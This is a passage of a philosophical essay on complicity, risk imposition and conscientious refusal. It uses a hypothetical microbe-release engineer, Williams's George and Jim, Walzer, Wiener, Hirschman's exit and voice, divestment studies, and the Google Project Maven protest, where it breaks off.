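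But almost everything people do puts somebody at risk. A driver on the way to the shops might hit a pedestrian, and a person cooking dinner might burn down the flat upstairs. If everyone had a right not to be put at risk, hardly anybody could do anything. Hayenhjelm and Wolff (2012), in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*, call this the problem of paralysis. The revolver example is convincing partly because the risk is so high and the man has no good reason to impose it. A firm trying to clean up the sea can claim that its risk is lower and that it has a good reason for imposing it.

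One reply is that only risks above a certain threshold wrong people. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that most people would think it unacceptable to drive with a one-in-ten chance of running over a pedestrian, but acceptable if the chance were one in a billion. It is hard to say where between these the threshold lies. Another reply is that every risk infringes a right, but that a person may still impose the risk if they pay compensation. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* argues that both replies face serious practical problems, and that the objection seems to defeat a right against risk imposition unless somebody can explain where the threshold is.

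A limit on each person's risk also does not account for how many people share it. A firm that imposed even a one-in-a-billion risk of death on each of eight billion people could expect to kill eight of them. Nor can such a limit distinguish between an activity that is certain to kill 8,000 random people out of eight billion and one that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody, because each person's risk is one in a million in both cases. Anyone who shares Hans Jonas's view that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence will think the second much worse. Compensation would not help in the second case either, because nobody would be left to receive it.

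### Fair exchange and justification to each person

On another proposal, everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that right gives way if the risk is part of an equitable practice that benefits the people it endangers. Unlike the case of the man with the revolver, driving roughly passes this test, because most people whom cars endanger also benefit from having roads.

This test can give a different answer from adding up everybody's gains and losses. Suppose the release is worth 10 to each of 900 people on a polluted coast and 1 to each of 100 people inland, and that all of them face a 1% chance of losing 500. The expected loss is 5 each. Each person on the coast gains 10 − 5 = 5 on balance, while each person inland ends up with 1 − 5 = −4. The total is:

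(900 × 5) − (100 × 4) = +4,100

Someone who looks only at the total will approve the release, but the people inland have a good complaint. The people on the coast could answer this complaint by paying each person inland 4, which would take less than a tenth of what the coast gains.

Contractualists, who think an act is permissible only if it can be justified to each person it affects, reach similar conclusions, but they disagree about when it must be justifiable. Before the release, someone on the coast could reasonably accept the odds. Afterwards, a patient there whose dialysis machine has failed may not accept good odds as a justification. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the later standpoint as viable, but acknowledges that it seems to prohibit many socially valuable activities. Endörfer, writing in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, thinks banning them would be a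 very great loss. He expects any compromise to rely heavily on compensating the people such activities harm.

These tests are much harder to apply when nobody knows the odds. If the chance of losing 500 could be from 0.1% to 5%, the release is worth between +9.5 and −15 to each person on the coast, so nobody can tell whether the exchange is fair. Steigleder remarks in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights have so far produced only philosophical sketches.

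People can still judge how a firm behaves when it does not know the odds. Has it looked for the problems it could easily find? Has it told the people it will endanger about what it does not know, and given them a real say? Can it stop the microbe if something goes wrong? A firm that ignores these questions is reckless whatever the microbe turns out to do, and employees who knowingly help it ignore them are complicit in that recklessness. It is much harder to accuse the staff of a firm that has taken these steps and remains uncertain. Whether Ana is complicit therefore depends more on the firm's conduct, much of which she can observe, than on the microbe's effects. The exception is a product that might kill everyone, because even a careful firm could not get everybody's consent to that.

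### Silence and staying on

Suppose Ana finds that the microbe survives for a week in tap water. Her manager leaves the result out of the final report, and Ana says nothing.

In *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, Donohue argues that silence is complicity when the person had a duty to speak. One example is a board member who knows that a corporation is doing something seriously wrong but says nothing to the other directors, regulators or the press. On this view he is complicit even if speaking up would have changed nothing. Donohue's dissertation acknowledges that it is tempting to reply that he is guilty only of neglecting his own duty and bears no responsibility for what the corporation did.

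Philosophers who think complicity requires a causal contribution have to ask what effect the silence had. Gardner accepts that failing to prevent a wrong can make someone an accomplice, but he says complicity often takes something more active because people can usually prevent their own wrongs more easily than other people's. Lepora and Goodin call looking the other way connivance and count it as complicity only if it could contribute to the wrong, for example by making the wrongdoer confident that nobody will object next time.

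These differences hardly matter in Ana's case. A regulator will assume that a safety engineer who reports no problem has found none, so her silence both helps the firm get approval and breaches her duty. The theories are more likely to disagree about a receptionist who overhears a conversation about the tap water. Her silence probably has no effect on the approval, and it is less clear that her job includes a duty to report what she hears.

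Staying at a firm can be complicity too, but Pauer-Studer rejects the rule that everyone with a professional role in an organisation is complicit in what it does, because some members try to subvert the organisation. She asks instead whether a person's description of their own role makes sense, given what the organisation does.

Her main example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the courts of the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. Morgen prosecuted SS officers for corruption and for killing prisoners without orders. After inspecting Auschwitz in 1943, he arrested the head of its Gestapo for 2,000 murders, and he persuaded a court to issue a warrant for Adolf Eichmann over stolen diamonds. He took considerable personal risks. But he could not prosecute Hitler or Himmler for ordering the extermination of the Jews, and Himmler allowed his most prominent trial because it would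 deter camp commandants from corruption. Morgen thought of himself as an ordinary judge pursuing justice, but Pauer-Studer argues that he was complicit because nobody could be that kind of judge within the SS.

The same test is useful for a firm with a risky product, though such a firm is nothing like the SS. Ana thinks her job is to keep the microbe safe. This is believable if the firm has ever delayed or changed something because of her results. If it never has, and mainly uses her reports to reassure the regulator, then her job is in effect to provide that reassurance. Brock reports that Lepora and Goodin add that simply staying close to a wrongdoer can contribute to the wrong if the wrongdoer takes it as approval. A firm that shows off its safety team to investors benefits from every member of that team, including those who object in private. Leo Szilard also stayed on the atomic bomb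 project, but after his petition nobody could have mistaken this for approval.

### Does reducing the harm remove complicity?

Ana might answer that she stays to make the release safer. Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity can be the right choice when it is the only way to achieve a greater good, but that it is still wrong in itself. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* quotes them as preferring this view to the view that people with pure intentions do nothing wrong. They think Oskar Schindler, for example, was complicit with the Nazi regime and still acted rightly.

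Gardner's theory allows a different answer. He thinks at least some questions of justification have to be settled before anyone can say whether a person is an accomplice. If Ana helps the firm in order to prevent something worse, she might not be an accomplice at all. *An ethical defense of safer supply* describes a similar argument by Timothy Kirschenheiter and John Corvino about needle exchanges and supervised injection sites. They argue that even if drug use is immoral, these services are not complicit in it, at least if conduct is wrong because of the harm that results.

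Both answers may be right about different parts of Ana's job. Suppose that without her there would be a 40% chance that the regulator approves the release and a 10% chance that the microbe spreads once released, making the overall chance of disaster 4%. Ana's design changes cut the chance of spreading to 4%, but her careful reports raise the chance of approval to 80%. The overall chance of disaster falls to 3.2%, although she has doubled the chance that the firm will expose people to the risk. If she had cut the chance of spreading only to 6%, the overall chance would have risen to 4.8%.

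Her design changes, taken alone, only reduce harm, so they need no excuse, but her reports help the firm do something that may be wrong. Even if the lower risk outweighs that help, she has still given it.

If Ana's good work removed her complicity, she would owe nobody an explanation. If it only outweighs her complicity, she should keep looking for ways to make the microbe safer without speeding up its release, and she may owe the people it endangers an honest account of what she knows. Lawford-Smith complains that Lepora and Goodin do not say what complicit people are obliged to do. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an essay on Kutz's book, suggests that the Dresden airmen owed regret and self-scrutiny even if they did not affect how many people died.

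The balance can also change while Ana stays at the firm. If her managers drop her design changes to save money but keep sending her earlier reports to the regulator, the chance of spreading goes back to 10%, but the chance of approval remains 80%. The overall chance of disaster is then 8%, twice what it would have been without her.

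## May a person refuse in order to keep their own hands clean?

Suppose Ana had foreseen all this and turned the job down. If taking it would have cut the chance of disaster from 4% to 3.2%, people on the coast could fairly ask why her conscience mattered more than their water supply. Bernard Williams, who devised the example of George the chemist, defended some refusals of this kind while accepting that they can make things worse.

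### George and Jim

In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he knows that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will probably do the research faster. He is helping George partly because the other candidate's zeal alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

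Williams also describes Jim, a botanist who wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them, after which the other nineteen will go free. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. The villagers beg him to accept.

Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness or satisfaction they produce, would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams thinks they would find both answers obvious. He believes they are wrong about George and probably right about Jim, though not obviously so, and that they ignore something important in both cases.

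Consequentialists ignore the idea that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves. They hold people just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they bring about, which Williams calls negative responsibility. He accepts that if Jim refuses, the victims' relatives can truthfully tell him that he could have prevented the deaths. But Jim does not make the soldiers shoot anyone. The soldiers have their own plans, and his refusal only leaves them free to carry them out.

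Someone might excuse George but not Jim for refusing if they give less weight to harm they allow than to harm they do. Let *w* be the weight of harm allowed relative to harm done. A strict consequentialist sets *w* at 1, and someone who thinks we never answer for other people's acts sets it at 0. Suppose George would do 100 units of harm in the job and his rival would do 120. Refusing is better for George if 120*w* is less than 100, which means *w* is below about 0.83. Jim kills one person if he shoots and allows twenty deaths if he refuses, so refusing is better for him only if 20*w* is less than 1, which means *w* is below 0.05. Anyone whose *w* is between 0.05 and about 0.83 will agree with Williams about both cases.

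Williams thought people should try to understand their deepest objections before weighing them against anything, and he would not have settled the matter with a formula. He also wondered how much it matters that the villagers are standing in front of Jim, while the victims of George's laboratory are hypothetical.

### The integrity objection

Williams uses "commitment" to mean a project or attitude that someone takes so seriously that they have built their life, or part of it, around it. It might be a cause, a career or another person. A utilitarian can count the satisfaction George gets from opposing chemical weapons, but only as one item in a total that includes everyone else's satisfactions. If the total favours taking the job, the utilitarian must conclude that George should set his opposition aside.

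Yet the total depends largely on what other people have decided to do. Somebody chose to run the laboratory, and the rival wants to work there. If they had chosen differently, George would have had no reason to help develop weapons. Williams finds it absurd to demand that a man give up a conviction he has built his life around because other people's plans have changed the total. If George complied, his actions would no longer come from his own convictions, which is why Williams calls the demand "an attack on his integrity".

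Williams's argument does not depend on the results of George's refusal. He grants that the world will probably be a little worse if George refuses, but denies that this settles what George should do. He considers two side effects that might favor refusing, but relies on neither. George might be miserable in the laboratory, but someone who really accepted the utilitarian calculation would regard that misery as irrational. His refusal might also inspire other chemists, but he is too obscure to set much of an example. Jonathan Glover placed more hope in such side effects than Williams did.

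The objection also applies only to people who have such a commitment, and many graduates, as William MacAskill pointed out, have none to betray. Nor does it give any reason to think that a commitment is a good one. A chemist who had built his life around inventing nerve gases would also have to betray his deepest projects if he stopped for the general good, but hardly anyone would think that this entitled him to continue. Integrity explains why refusing matters so much to George, but the reason to respect his refusal comes partly from what the weapons do to people.

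### The charge of self-indulgence

Critics may reply that George is keeping himself pure at other people's expense, which Glover described as a possessive attitude to one's own virtue. Williams answered in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1976) that the accusation is about a person's motive, and that many people who refuse do not have that motive.

He distinguishes caring about something from caring about oneself as a person who cares about it. A generous man thinks about the person who needs help, while a self-indulgent one thinks about his own generosity and enjoys having expressed it. George would be self-indulgent if he refused in order to preserve his image of himself as a man of principle, but not if he refused because he hates what chemical weapons do. A utilitarian who abandons a dependent friend for the sake of the general welfare may have the same fault, if he is mostly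 admiring his own impartiality.

On this account, integrity is not a motive. People show integrity when they act on what they care about most, and a person who refuses a job "for the sake of my integrity" is thinking about the wrong thing. Williams says something similar about the thought "not through me", meaning that others may do evil but I will not bring it about. The motive behind that thought could be fear of contamination, pride, or concern for the victims.

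Williams admits that such motives are hard to tell apart, even in oneself. He treats a great personal sacrifice as some evidence that a person is not being self-indulgent. George would make such a sacrifice, but his wife and children would also suffer, and they did not choose it. How George responds after turning the job down might be better evidence. If he cares about the people these weapons could kill, he should still be worried about the rival, and he might look for some way to oppose the laboratory from outside. If he feels only relief, his critics' charge of self-indulgence probably has some merit.

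But a good motive does not make a refusal right. Jim might refuse out of sincere horror at killing, with no concern for his image, and nineteen people he could have saved would still die.

### Walzer on dirty hands

In *Political Action*, the American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973) considers the opposite case, in which someone does the terrible thing. He imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war and who believes that torture is always wrong. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to explode within a day, and the politician's forces have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are. The politician orders the man tortured. Walzer thinks the politician may have done the right thing and yet be guilty of a moral crime, which is what he means by having dirty hands.

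Many philosophers think this is a contradiction, because an act cannot be both right and wrong. A utilitarian can say that moral rules only summarise what has usually worked, so breaking one is not wrong when it does more good. The utilitarian can even approve of the politician's guilt, since leaders who feel guilty will be slower to break the rules. Walzer replies that a politician who became convinced that he had done nothing wrong, and that his guilt was merely useful, would probably stop feeling it.

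*Dirty hands defended* answers more directly that necessity can make it permissible to override a duty to someone, even though doing so still wrongs them. This seems right, because the prisoner still has a complaint against the politician even if what he said saved many strangers.

Walzer also thinks people who dirty their hands should be punished. The sociologist Max Weber admired politicians who suffer inwardly for what they have done, but Walzer points out that such politicians choose their own punishment, and he suspects some of them of hypocrisy. He prefers Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, whose heroes kill for a just cause and then accept execution. Nobody executes politicians for acts like these, so Walzer thinks the rest of us must find some way to punish them.

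Walzer and Williams may disagree less about George than one would expect. Walzer's politician asked for his position, and his supporters rely on him for results, so he may fail in his duty if he keeps his hands clean. Walzer thinks other people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things, much as a suspect has a right not to incriminate himself. Williams also treats politicians as a separate problem, partly because other people depend on them. George has taken on no such role and can turn the job down. If he later became the official in charge of destroying a country's chemical weapons, disgust would hardly justify refusing to negotiate with their makers.

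### Dirty hands when the wrong is uncertain

*Beyond right and wrong* (Malkopoulou and Dhar, 2023) observes that moralists who write about dirty hands typically discuss acts that will cause "severe and certain harm". Walzer's politician knows that he is wronging the prisoner and is unsure only whether doing so will save anyone. Walzer allows for this doubt when he says that politicians commit crimes they "only think ought to be committed". But someone helping to build a new technology is often unsure whether they are wronging anyone at all.

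One could wait for the results before judging an act. Walzer finds this idea in the work of the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, for whom the anguish of dirty hands comes from not knowing how things will turn out. On this view, the act was a crime unless the good results arrive to justify it. Walzer objects that results have many causes, including luck, and that success does not cancel what the politician did to his victim. His objection is convincing about torture, but it does not show that an engineer has dirty hands if their work wronged nobody when they did it.

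Walzer gives the example of a firing squad in which officers load a few of the rifles with blanks, as they sometimes do, so that no member knows whether he fired a real bullet. If the execution is just, Walzer thinks the trick harmlessly spares the men some pain. But suppose one of them believes the prisoner is innocent and takes part for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him, Walzer doubts that his belief was ever serious. The same doubt applies to an engineer who thinks a product is unacceptably dangerous but is comforted by not knowing whether their own part of it matters.

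The squad knows there is a prisoner, while builders of a new technology may not know whether they will have any victims. If they are reckless, they do wrong even if nobody gets hurt, as Ana's firm would. If they are as careful as anyone could be and somebody still dies, they have caused a death but probably have not committed a crime. Williams elsewhere used the term "agent-regret" for what a careful driver feels after running over a child, which is heavier than a bystander's regret but is not guilt.

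Walzer's idea therefore applies to people who knowingly do wrong now, such as by hiding a test result to keep a valuable project alive, however the project turns out. It does not apply to someone who has been careful and honest but worries that the work might still end badly.

### Norbert Wiener's refusal

The mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to take part in work whose effects he thought he knew. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had done military research during the war. He also founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to The New York Review of Books, the atomic bombings outraged him, and he blamed the scientists who had let the government exploit their skills.

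An engineer working on guided missiles asked Norbert Wiener for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government during the war. *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006) identifies the engineer's employer as Boeing. Wiener refused, and The Atlantic Monthly published his reply in January 1947.

In his letter *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), Wiener acknowledged that scholars customarily share their work with anyone who seriously asks for it. But he argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving information is not always innocent, since the scientists who built the bomb had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it. He thought that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, without protecting civilians at home. He promised not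 to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

He did not claim that refusing would stop the missiles. He told the engineer to ask the government, which owned the paper, for a copy. He admitted that he could protest only "pro forma", but he was glad the paper was hard to get because this gave him the chance to raise the moral question. He also sent the letter to other scientists so that they could decide for themselves how to answer any similar requests.

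Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the American socialist newspaper Labor Action, called Wiener's refusal honourable but of limited use, and thought some of his critics had lower moral standards but better logic. This is fair if Wiener's aim was to keep the paper from Boeing, but less fair if he meant his letter to start an argument among scientists.

The letter does not read like moral self-indulgence either. Nearly all of Wiener's reasons concern the people missiles would kill and the people who would control the weapons. He also gave something up for his views. Triclot reports that he left computing, whose funding came mostly from the military, and worked on artificial limbs and similar devices for disabled people.

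Wiener's moral objection rested partly on a forecast that was too confident and wrong in places. Armies later used guided missiles to defend cities against aircraft and other missiles, and no country has yet fired a nuclear-armed missile in war.

Wiener was much less sure about his own invention. In a passage from *Cybernetics*, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), he wrote that he did not know whether it would be good for humanity if machines took over disagreeable work. Here he did not recommend silence, because he thought that scientists who suppressed the new methods would only leave them to the most irresponsible and corruptible engineers. He thought scientists should make sure the public understood what was coming, and do their own research in fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology.

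In 1949, a large industrial company asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control systems. He turned it down and wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the car workers' union. In that letter, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949), he predicted factories without employees and an unemployment crisis within ten to twenty years. He did not want to be responsible for this, but thought that refusing was "manifestly not enough", because other people would soon offer industry the same ideas and the technology would go to people less friendly to workers. He offered to support the union whether it chose to make the machines itself or try to suppress them. Triclot says that Wiener and Reuther considered a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists, but it came to nothing.

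Wiener worried about who else would develop automation but not about who else would supply Boeing, and he had reasonable grounds for treating the two differently. He saw no good use for guided missiles, so he had no reason to care which engineers built them. Automation could go well or badly depending on who controlled it, so he had a reason to stay involved even while he refused to work for the company.

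### Withdrawing to be useful

The idea that someone can serve others by withdrawing is very old. The Roman philosopher Seneca advised the emperor Nero for years before withdrawing from his court. Seneca was a Stoic, and the Stoics taught that people should work for the common good until they die. In *On Leisure*, he defends retirement against a reader who accuses him of deserting to the Epicureans, the rival school that recommended a private life.

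Seneca replies that the Epicureans and Stoics differ mainly in where they start. Epicurus said that a wise man will stay out of politics unless special circumstances require him to take part, and Zeno, the first Stoic, said that he will take part unless special circumstances prevent him. Seneca interprets Zeno's exception broadly. He allows a person to withdraw if the state is too corrupt to be helped, if they have too little influence, or if their health is poor. He compares this to a sailor refusing to put to sea in a worn-out ship.

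The duty to be useful remains after someone withdraws. Seneca says we should help many people if we can, otherwise a few, otherwise our neighbours, and failing that ourselves, because improving ourselves makes us more able to help others. He also says we all belong to two commonwealths, the city of our birth and a much larger one that includes all of humanity and the gods. Zeno and Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school, never governed anything, yet Seneca thinks they did more for humanity through philosophy than they could have by commanding armies.

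This is a good defence of someone like Wiener, who kept writing and turned to medical devices, but a poor one of someone who withdraws and does nothing. Seneca himself calls virtue without action "an incomplete and feeble good thing". His last argument goes too far. He says that leisure is necessary for everyone because no existing state is fit for a wise man, since Athens condemned Socrates and Carthage was cruel and full of factions. By that standard nobody would have to work for an imperfect institution, and imperfect people would run all such institutions.

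### Answering for an absence

Williams thought strict negative responsibility asks too much, but it would be just as extreme to say people are never responsible for what happens after they leave. Suppose Ana's manager removes the tap-water result from the report, and she resigns without telling anyone. The regulator then approves the release without knowing about the result. Ana is almost as responsible for this as if she had stayed and kept quiet, because she knew what would happen, it was her job to prevent it, and one letter might have stopped it.

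George is responsible for much less, because the rival is responsible for his own research and George could take his place only by doing work he abhors. But if George knows something alarming about the rival that others do not, he should probably tell someone, since refusing the work does not excuse him from preventing harm in easier ways.

Williams deliberately leaves open how hard people have to look for harms they could prevent. They should at least not protect a clear conscience by choosing not to look. An engineer who leaves a project without asking who will take over the safety tests cannot plead ignorance if nobody does.

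Many refusals between these cases are permissible but not compulsory. If a job involves only a modest risk of contributing to harm, one engineer may turn it down because of a deep commitment and another may accept it in good conscience. Refusal is compulsory when the work would wrong people and no reason is strong enough to justify it, whatever the engineer's commitments are. Refusal is impermissible when too much depends on the person refusing, as in Jim's case, or when they have accepted a post that others rely on and leave without warning.

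### Conscience and ignorance

George knows what chemical weapons are for, but he may not know how many people his laboratory's work will kill. If his rival would always do 1.2 times as much harm as he would, refusing is better when *w* is below 0.83, whether the harm is 100 units or 100,000, so he doesn't need to know the amount to make this comparison. His objection is weaker if nobody knows whether the work will do harm on balance. The work might save lives, in which case he could be giving up a job and imposing hardship on his family to stay out of something good.

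Ignorance also weakens the case against refusing. Williams assumed what he called a reliable choice, in which refusing will, beyond reasonable doubt, lead to something worse. Few people deciding whether to take part in a new technology face a choice like that. Anyone who tells them that their refusal will lead to deaths is usually guessing too, so they need less justification for refusing than George did. For the same reason, they have weaker grounds for condemning colleagues who stay.

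Appeals to conscience are stronger when the act is plainly wrong and only its benefits are uncertain. Williams accepts that the more horrible an act is, the more probable its good result must be. Suppose Ana can keep her influence over the microbe's design only by signing a false report. Let *W* be how wrong it is to sign, *B* the good her influence might do, and *p* the probability that it does. Even someone willing to weigh the wrong against the good should sign only if *pB* is greater than *W*. If *B* is 100, *p* must be above 30% when *W* is 30 and above 60% when *W* is 60. If Ana can say only that *p* is between 5% and 50%, she may be unsure when *W* is 30 but should refuse when it is 60.

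A refusal based on a forecast is easier to undermine than one based on a duty of honesty, and a person who refuses because of a forecast should keep checking it after leaving.

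## Does leaving or staying do more to change an institution?

Norbert Wiener did not expect that his refusal would stop Boeing's missiles. But many people who leave an organisation hope to change what it does, and so do many who stay and argue. Which group is more likely to succeed depends largely on how much the organisation needs them and on what their colleagues do.

### Hirschman's theory

Albert Hirschman traced his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) to something he had noticed in Nigeria. The state railway gave poor service, and lorries were taking its business even on very long routes. This competition did not force the railway to improve, though economists would normally expect it to. Hirschman explained that the railway's managers hardly felt the loss of customers because they could fall back on public money. The customers who switched to lorries were also the ones who would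 otherwise have complained most loudly.

Exit changes an institution only if managers notice that people are leaving, suffer from it, and still have time to fix the problem. They learn nothing if nobody leaves, and if everybody leaves at once the organisation collapses before it can recover. So exit works best when some members leave quickly while others stay and keep the organisation running. It fails when newcomers replace the leavers as fast as they go, as when several equally bad firms keep swapping dissatisfied customers.

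Voice takes more effort than exit. People who complain spend time and may annoy their boss, while everyone shares the benefit of any improvement, so people are tempted to leave the complaining to others. Hirschman thought people would bother if they expected to have some influence and had no attractive alternative. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) tested part of this in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, using tweets to major US airlines. Customers tweeted more when service got worse, especially where one airline dominated the market and they had few alternatives. This is good evidence about when people complain, but much weaker evidence about whether complaining changes anything.

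Exit can also weaken voice. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about education are often the first to move their children to private schools. Those parents would also have fought hardest to improve the state school, which now declines with less resistance. The same could happen at a company where 30 of the 100 engineers object to a military contract. If 18 of them resign and the company replaces them with people who don't mind the contract, only 12 of the 100 will object.

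The possibility of exit strengthens voice, though, because managers listen more carefully to people who might go. Suppose the contract is worth 15 to the company and losing any of the 30 engineers would cost it 1. They all say they will resign unless the company drops the contract, and managers think each has a probability *t* of meaning it. Keeping the contract then costs the company an expected 30*t* in lost staff, so managers should drop it if:

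30*t* > 15

This means *t* must be above 0.5. Now suppose 18 of the engineers leave without warning. The company has lost those 18 whatever it does next, and the rest can threaten it with the loss of at most 12 more. Managers will therefore keep the contract even if they are certain all 12 would go. The departures leave the company worse off than if it had never signed the contract, but they do not end the contract.

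The 18 could have done better by offering to return once the company dropped the contract. Managers could then have recovered 18 by giving up 15. Hirschman described a boycott as an exit by people who promise to return if the organisation changes.

Hirschman thought loyalty helped because it makes people slower to leave, which gives voice time to work. But members who would never leave can't threaten to, and members who can leave very easily may not bother to object. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later article on Hirschman's ideas, predicts that leaders will respond both when members can leave easily and when they can't leave at all, and will respond least in between. People who are trapped together have a strong reason to organise, but when only some members leave, the group tends to break up. Many technology employees are probably in between, since they could find other work but would lose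 company shares or a visa.

### Evidence from investors

Economists have measured exit and voice among investors more carefully than anyone has among employees. An investor can exit by selling shares, which is called divestment when the motive is to avoid or change a company's conduct. An investor can also stay and use voice by voting at shareholders' meetings or by talking to managers privately, which fund managers call engagement.

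When an investor sells shares, the company loses no money, because another investor buys them. Divestment can still hurt the company if it lowers the share price. Buyers then expect a higher return, which raises the company's cost of capital, or what it pays to raise money for new projects. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) calculated how much divestment would raise the cost of capital, based on the fraction of money that avoids the targeted companies, the fraction of the market those companies make up, and how closely their returns follow those of other companies.

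One can derive a simple version of the calculation by assuming that investors care only about average returns and risk, and that both groups of shares are equally volatile. Let *m* be the extra return investors demand for holding shares at all, *f* the fraction of money that avoids the targeted companies, *d* those companies' share of the market, and *c* the correlation between their returns and those of other companies. The rise in their cost of capital is then roughly:

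*m* × *f*/(1 − *f*) × *d* × (1 − *c*²)

Berk and van Binsbergen put *f* at just under 2% in the United States and *d* at about a quarter. If *m* is 6 percentage points and *c* is 0.93, both plausible figures, the formula gives a rise in the cost of capital of about 0.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Their own estimate is 0.44, or $44,000 a year on a billion dollars of capital, which is unlikely to make anyone cancel a power station. With the same figures, *f* would have to be about 83% to raise the cost of capital by a full percentage point. Berk and van Binsbergen likewise conclude that divestment would need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

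The estimate depends on how much money one assumes is avoiding these companies. In an interview for Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, a member of the team said that even a trade group's much higher count of that money gave an effect of only 8 basis points. The team also checked the prediction against the market and found that share prices hardly moved when a change in environmental or social ratings caused a company to join or leave the index that the largest social index fund follows.

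Other studies have found that companies with poor ratings do pay more for capital. *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (Advisor Perspectives, 2022) cites a 2019 study in which a one-standard-deviation drop in a company's rating was associated with expected returns 13 basis points a month higher, or about 1.6 percentage points a year. This is hundreds of times Berk and van Binsbergen's figure. But a badly rated company may also be more likely to face lawsuits or new regulations, and investors would want a higher return for that risk even if no one had divested for moral reasons. The index test better isolates the effect of moral investors, although it covers only changes in one index.

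In theory, staying and voting works better than leaving. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models companies that harm outsiders and investors who care about that harm to different degrees. Voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, while exit does so only if all of them are significantly so.

For example, suppose a company could spend 100 to prevent harm worth 300 to strangers. A woman who owns 0.1% of its shares would pay 0.1. Everyone else would gain about 200, after subtracting what the other shareholders pay. She cares about other people's welfare 1% as much as her own, so that gain is worth 2 to her. She will therefore vote for the change, and would do so even if she cared about others only a tenth as much. Her vote is unlikely to be decisive, but voting takes almost no effort. By contrast, if selling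 her shares raised the chance of the change by one in 10,000, the sale would be worth only 0.0002 to her, which probably would not cover the dealing fee.

If most shareholders are purely selfish, they will vote against paying anything. Broccardo and colleagues find that exit is then the more effective strategy, though neither generally achieves the best outcome. In *Exit vs. Voice* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, they also say that individuals' reasons for joining an exit do not match society's interests, so exit can leave things worse than if everyone were selfish.

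The model depends on shareholders being able to vote on the harmful decision and on managers obeying the vote, but neither is guaranteed. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, the two founders have long held a majority of the votes, so persuading most of the other shareholders would not be enough.

Investors also try persuasion in private. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) analysed the internal records of a large institutional investor that approached 613 US companies a total of 2,152 times between 1999 and 2009 about environmental, social and governance problems. About 18% of the approaches succeeded. Success was more likely when companies had reputations to protect and the means to make the change, and when investors worked together on environmental and social issues. Share prices tended to do unusually well after a success and showed no unusual movement after a failure.

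A success rate of 18% is respectable for private conversations, but the investor did not necessarily cause all of those changes. It chose which companies to approach, and some would probably have made the changes anyway. The requests also may not have threatened a company's main business, and persuading a manufacturer to publish its emissions is much easier than persuading it to stop manufacturing.

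### Why employees may have more power

Divestment fails mainly because investors can easily replace one share with another. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, van Binsbergen said that some investors need almost no incentive to take on more "dirty" shares. Good engineers are harder to replace. In the formula for divestment, *c* is low when substitutes are poor. If *c* were 0.5 instead of 0.93, the same amount of divestment would have more than five times the effect. The comparison between engineers and shares is loose, but it shows why a small group with scarce skills could matter more than a small group of shareholders.

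A resignation also directly deprives the company of the person's work, unless someone just as good soon takes over. It is a stronger signal than an investor's sale because an engineer who resigns may give up a salary, colleagues and years of work, so other people can reasonably infer that the engineer means it. An investor can look principled while giving up very little, since they can buy something nearly identical the same day.

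But employees usually have no vote, so the part of Broccardo and colleagues' model that most strongly favours voice does not apply to them unless they can persuade shareholders or managers to act for them. Their voice depends more on threatening to leave.

### Project Maven

The best-known test of that threat in the AI industry began with Google's contract with the US Defense Department. The department started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and Google was an early partner, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Google's AI helped the military analyse footage from surveillance drones.

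Details of the contract leaked in March 2018. Within weeks more than 4,000 employees had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Google Employees Push Back on Government Surveillance Contracts*. About a dozen engineers resigned. (Thubron, in *Google isn't backing away from Pentagon AI work, it's doubling down*, gives slightly higher figures: more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations.)

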